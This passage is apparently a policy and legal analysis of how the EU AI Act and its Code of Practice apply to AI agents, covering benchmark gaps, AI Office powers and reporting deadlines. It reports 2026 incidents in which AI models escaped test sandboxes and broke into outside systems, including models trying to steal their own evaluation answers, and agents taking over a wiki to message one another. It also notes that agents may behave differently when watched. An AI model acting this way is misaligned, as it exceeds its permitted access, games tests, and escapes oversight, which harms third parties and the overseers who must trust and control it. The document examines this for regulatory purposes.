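Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing limits on tools outside the model, because software that blocks a payment works even when someone has tricked the model into requesting it. That software normally belongs to the agent's provider or the deployer. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg argue more broadly that oversight should shift towards the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates an agent's models, tools and other agents. Their proposal would put the duty closer to the connections that cause the problems, but it would also require regulators to supervise far more companies than the handful that make the leading models.

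Better information could ease the dispute without shifting duties from one provider to another. Nannini and colleagues think an agent provider's first task is to make a full inventory of its agent's external actions, connected systems and affected people. If agent providers shared these inventories, model providers would have to guess much less. The Code's recitals recognise the value of this cooperation and mention agreements to share information, but no Measure obliges an agent provider to take part.

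The AI Office could settle part of the question. Under the Code, signatories will interpret the safety chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance, so the Office could clarify "foreseeable" without a new Code. The Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which the European Commission says is meant to make signatories apply the Code coherently.

Harms that arise between agents would be hard to address even with clear guidance. Nugteren, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, recalls that trading algorithms temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, although no individual system had malfunctioned. In such a case, a provider testing its own model might find nothing wrong. The Code recognises interactions between AI systems as a source of risk, but Gardhouse and Oueslati are right that it doesn't make clear what a model provider must do about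 agents it does not control.

### What public tests measure

Foreseeing which tools a model will use helps only if the provider can test how well the model uses them. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked whether public benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report scores, cover the capabilities listed in the Code. They reviewed the documents of five leading developers, chose five commonly used benchmarks, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

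The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tested. They had compared three models against expert labels for 597 questions, and Gemini's labels matched the experts' most closely. Its score for capabilities was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Gemini found 191 questions on tool use, about one in a thousand, and five on autonomy. It found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

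The figure for tool use is probably too high. Of the 191 questions, 179 came from Humanity's Last Exam, a written exam whose questions can be about a tool without requiring the model to operate one. The expert sample was also a poor check on rare labels. At the rates the study reports, it would have contained only about two questions on tool use, too few to show whether Gemini labelled such questions reliably. Gemini also assigned 245 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, to the control of physical systems, which looks like a mistake.

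The choice of benchmarks also limits the finding. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests because they saw little direct connection with safety. Their final six benchmarks did not include SWE-bench, in which a model repairs faults in real software projects, although their review had found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. The study therefore shows that popular knowledge exams measure almost nothing about tool use, but it does not show that developers had no way to test it. The researchers conclude only that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own, which is consistent with the Code's requirement to test models with their expected tools.

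Tests made for agents fill part of the gap. Vending-Bench, which two researchers published in February 2025, measures whether an agent can run a simulated vending business coherently over a long period. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models succeeded at more cyber tasks when testers gave them a larger budget. *Regulating AI Agents*, which cites both, also warns that agents can follow instructions when they expect to be watched and behave differently otherwise. Providers can now measure tool use directly, but a small testing budget or an obviously artificial setting could still make a model look safer in its Model Report than it is.

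## Enforcement after the agent incidents of 2026

Article 55 of the Act has applied to providers of the most capable new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office could engage with providers informally before that date and can now compel them. By 2 August, OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Google made a similar disclosure in September.

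### The AI Office's powers

Under Article 91, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are insufficient to judge compliance, the Office can access and evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can require safeguards against a systemic risk, or make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so a news report alone is not enough.

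Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". A provider that believes the Act does not cover its internal tests therefore risks a fine if it declines to answer questions about them. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

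The Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a secure channel for whistleblowers. This channel could matter more for tests than for finished products, because usually only a company's own staff see what a model does before release.

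### What happened

OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had left a test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that the models were trying to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation. OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented". The incident affected customers in the EU, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

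Days later, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials told Reuters that both firms had informed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly.

On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that, according to Google, the model believed the credentials it used were within the scope of the test. That sounds more like a mistake about the test's limits than an attempt to cheat, but it was still an intrusion into the three companies' systems.

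Two further OpenAI incidents occurred in the spring. In May, models that had escaped a test interacted with RubyGems, the registry where programmers share code packages for the Ruby language. OpenAI agents also occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used it to message one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

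All of these cases depended on tools, because a model needs a way to run commands and a network connection to break into anything. The Code requires testers to attach tools (Appendix 3.2). Under Appendix 3.4, testers should also have access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, where one exists, so a model may be most dangerous during safety testing.

The Hugging Face breach also complicates the Code's distinction between a model's skill with tools and its access to them, because OpenAI's models obtained more access than their test environment was supposed to allow. Once a model is skilled enough to widen its own access, a provider can no longer tell from the settings what the model can reach.

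### Sandboxes and reporting deadlines

A sandbox is a computing environment that isolates a program from everything outside it. Appendix 4.4 of the Code lists "sandboxes around models", such as virtual machines, among the security measures that a signatory must adopt or replace with others that achieve the same objective. Samwald and colleagues gave the measure the narrow purpose of reducing the risk that a model copies its own parameters out of the company. The appendix belongs to Commitment 6, on theft and unauthorised release of the model, and it does not mention outside organisations that the model might attack.

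Read literally, Appendix 4.4 does not address an agent that hacks another company without moving its own parameters. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because if a model can get from its sandbox to the internet, its parameters might be able to leave the same way. The sandbox would then have failed even at its narrow purpose of keeping the parameters in.

Other parts of the Code fit the incidents better. Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations throughout the model lifecycle, and Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed with "the development" of a model, as well as its sale, only if the systemic risks are acceptable. Those risks include loss of control and cyberattacks, so a signatory whose model has broken into a third party's servers would need to show why it could safely continue development. Under Measure 7.6, a serious incident involving "a similar model" can also be a reason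 to update a Model Report, so the Hugging Face breach may have required OpenAI's competitors to re-examine their own reports.

Under Measure 9.3, a signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes cyberattacks. The deadline is two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the signatory's response. A signatory that learned of a breach on 1 July would have to report by 6 July and, if the incident remained unresolved, send an update by 3 August. It would then have 60 days after resolving the incident to file a final report with a root cause analysis.

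The five days start when the company learns of the breach, so a company that does not watch its tests closely could go months without facing a deadline. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring signatories to track relevant information before anything goes wrong. It also encourages candour by stating in a recital that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report that the Act required on the RubyGems incident. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission had no power to impose fines until 2 August. It could argue that the duty continued after that date for as long as the report was missing, though no court has considered the point.

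OpenAI might argue that the incident was not serious enough. The Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), covers death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Cyberattacks appear in the Code's list of deadlines but not in that definition. The Commission evidently considered the RubyGems incident to qualify.

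The German wiki incident is harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that an agent-filled wiki is neither clearly a security breach nor clearly a serious harm. OpenAI treated it as a case of misalignment. The company filed a report with the EU, but a Commission spokesman would not say when, so it is unclear whether the report met the Act's standard of "without undue delay". The incident is difficult to classify because the Code ties its deadlines to damage, and agents that coordinate for two months on a website nobody uses may reveal a good deal about loss of control while harming almost no one. The Code calls a narrowly avoided incident a "near miss" but sets no separate deadline for reporting one.

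The EU duty matters more because American law is weaker in this area. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events.

### From information requests to possible proceedings

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had confirmed information requests and nothing beyond them.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Status |
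|---|---|---|
| 24 August | First formal information requests | Confirmed |
| 9 October | Virkkunen describes the requests to the Scientific Panel | Public speech |
| 14 October | Virkkunen says in Dublin that enforcement has started | Public speech |
| October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents | Confirmed |
| December or January 2027 | Formal proceedings against both companies | Reported plan only |

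The August requests also went to companies without known incidents. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the requests were the first use of the new powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

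In the October speeches, Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under security, the Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Virkkunen made these remarks at a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, which the European Commission had convened to discuss loss-of-control incidents and whether developers can still monitor their models. The Office is thus already asking about network access, although it treats this as a security issue rather than a tool issue.

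Virkkunen named no companies in Dublin. Euronews reported the same day that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report by the outlet Rapporteur that the questions cover how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU and how each company has since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

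Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a finding that either company broke the Act, and opening proceedings would not amount to one.

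Some campaigners want faster enforcement. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to back every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations. The RubyGems case is good evidence that the EU needs this. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, members of the Scientific Panel are also concerned that many incidents may go unreported.

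### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

Any proceedings would have to deal with Article 3(63), which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Article 2(8) similarly excludes research, testing and development before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Scannell also called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

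The Act's wording considerably supports Scannell. If an unreleased model is not a general-purpose AI model in the Act's sense, it cannot be one with systemic risk, and Article 55 does not apply to it. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a break-in that the developer did not want does not easily fit that description. The recitals refer to a model's entire lifecycle, but a recital cannot override an article, and a company facing a large fine can fairly expect the prohibition to be clear. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts have reached no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

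The Commission holds that the duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The best argument for this reading is that other provisions of the Act make little sense without it. Article 55(1)(b) lists risks from a model's development separately from those of its sale and use. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the condition for high-impact capabilities, and a provider can know this before training ends. Recital 115 provides for reports on serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". In practice, too, a provider that began assessing a model on the day of release could not prevent anything that went wrong earlier.

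This reading would limit the exclusion to experiments that never become products, so the Act would cover a model being prepared for release. The phrase "before they are placed on the market" weakens this reading because it seems to describe exactly such a model. A court might compromise by holding that the duties cover a model's development but that the Commission can enforce them only once the provider has released it. A model that a company kept for its own use would then stay outside the rules, however much damage it did.

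An unnamed Commission official took a narrower view, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but adding that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why a regulator would want to act, but does less to establish a legal basis. The duties already apply before an escape if they begin with pre-training, and if the exclusion covers testing, the official still has to identify the article that ends it when a model breaks into someone's server. Article 2(8) does keep "testing in real world conditions" within the Act, but that term refers to trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory.

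The dispute may matter less for OpenAI's Sol model. A company cannot rely on an exclusion for unreleased models if the model was already on sale, and the description of Sol as a "flagship" suggests that it was. However, Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market, so much of the case could depend on when each model became available in the EU.

OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a Code whose first recital covers development before release, so they would find it awkward to argue that risk management starts later. But the Commission fines breaches of the Act, not the Code, and signing a voluntary code cannot extend Article 55 to a model that the Act excludes.

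### Internet access as a target of enforcement

Even if the Commission won the argument about scope, its remedies would still be ones designed for products. Withdrawing or recalling a model achieves nothing if no customer has it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, told Soares that a provider can also say that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and moved to another. Pandit thinks regulators should clarify which mitigation measures they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until the provider fixes the safety problems.

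Until now, the provider has decided how much weight to give tool access. Under Pandit's proposal, the Office could decide directly what a model may connect to. Article 93 seems broad enough to allow such an order, provided that the Office has first evaluated the model and found serious grounds for concern.

A complete ban on internet access would prevent a company from testing a browsing agent under the realistic conditions that Appendix 3.2 requires. The Office could instead allow a simulated network or a short list of approved addresses. It would also have to check compliance by inspecting network settings and logs inside the company, which 40 safety specialists could not do often. Once a model is on sale, customers control many of its connections, so limits on internet access would be most effective inside the developer's own laboratory, where the Commission's legal authority is least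 certain.
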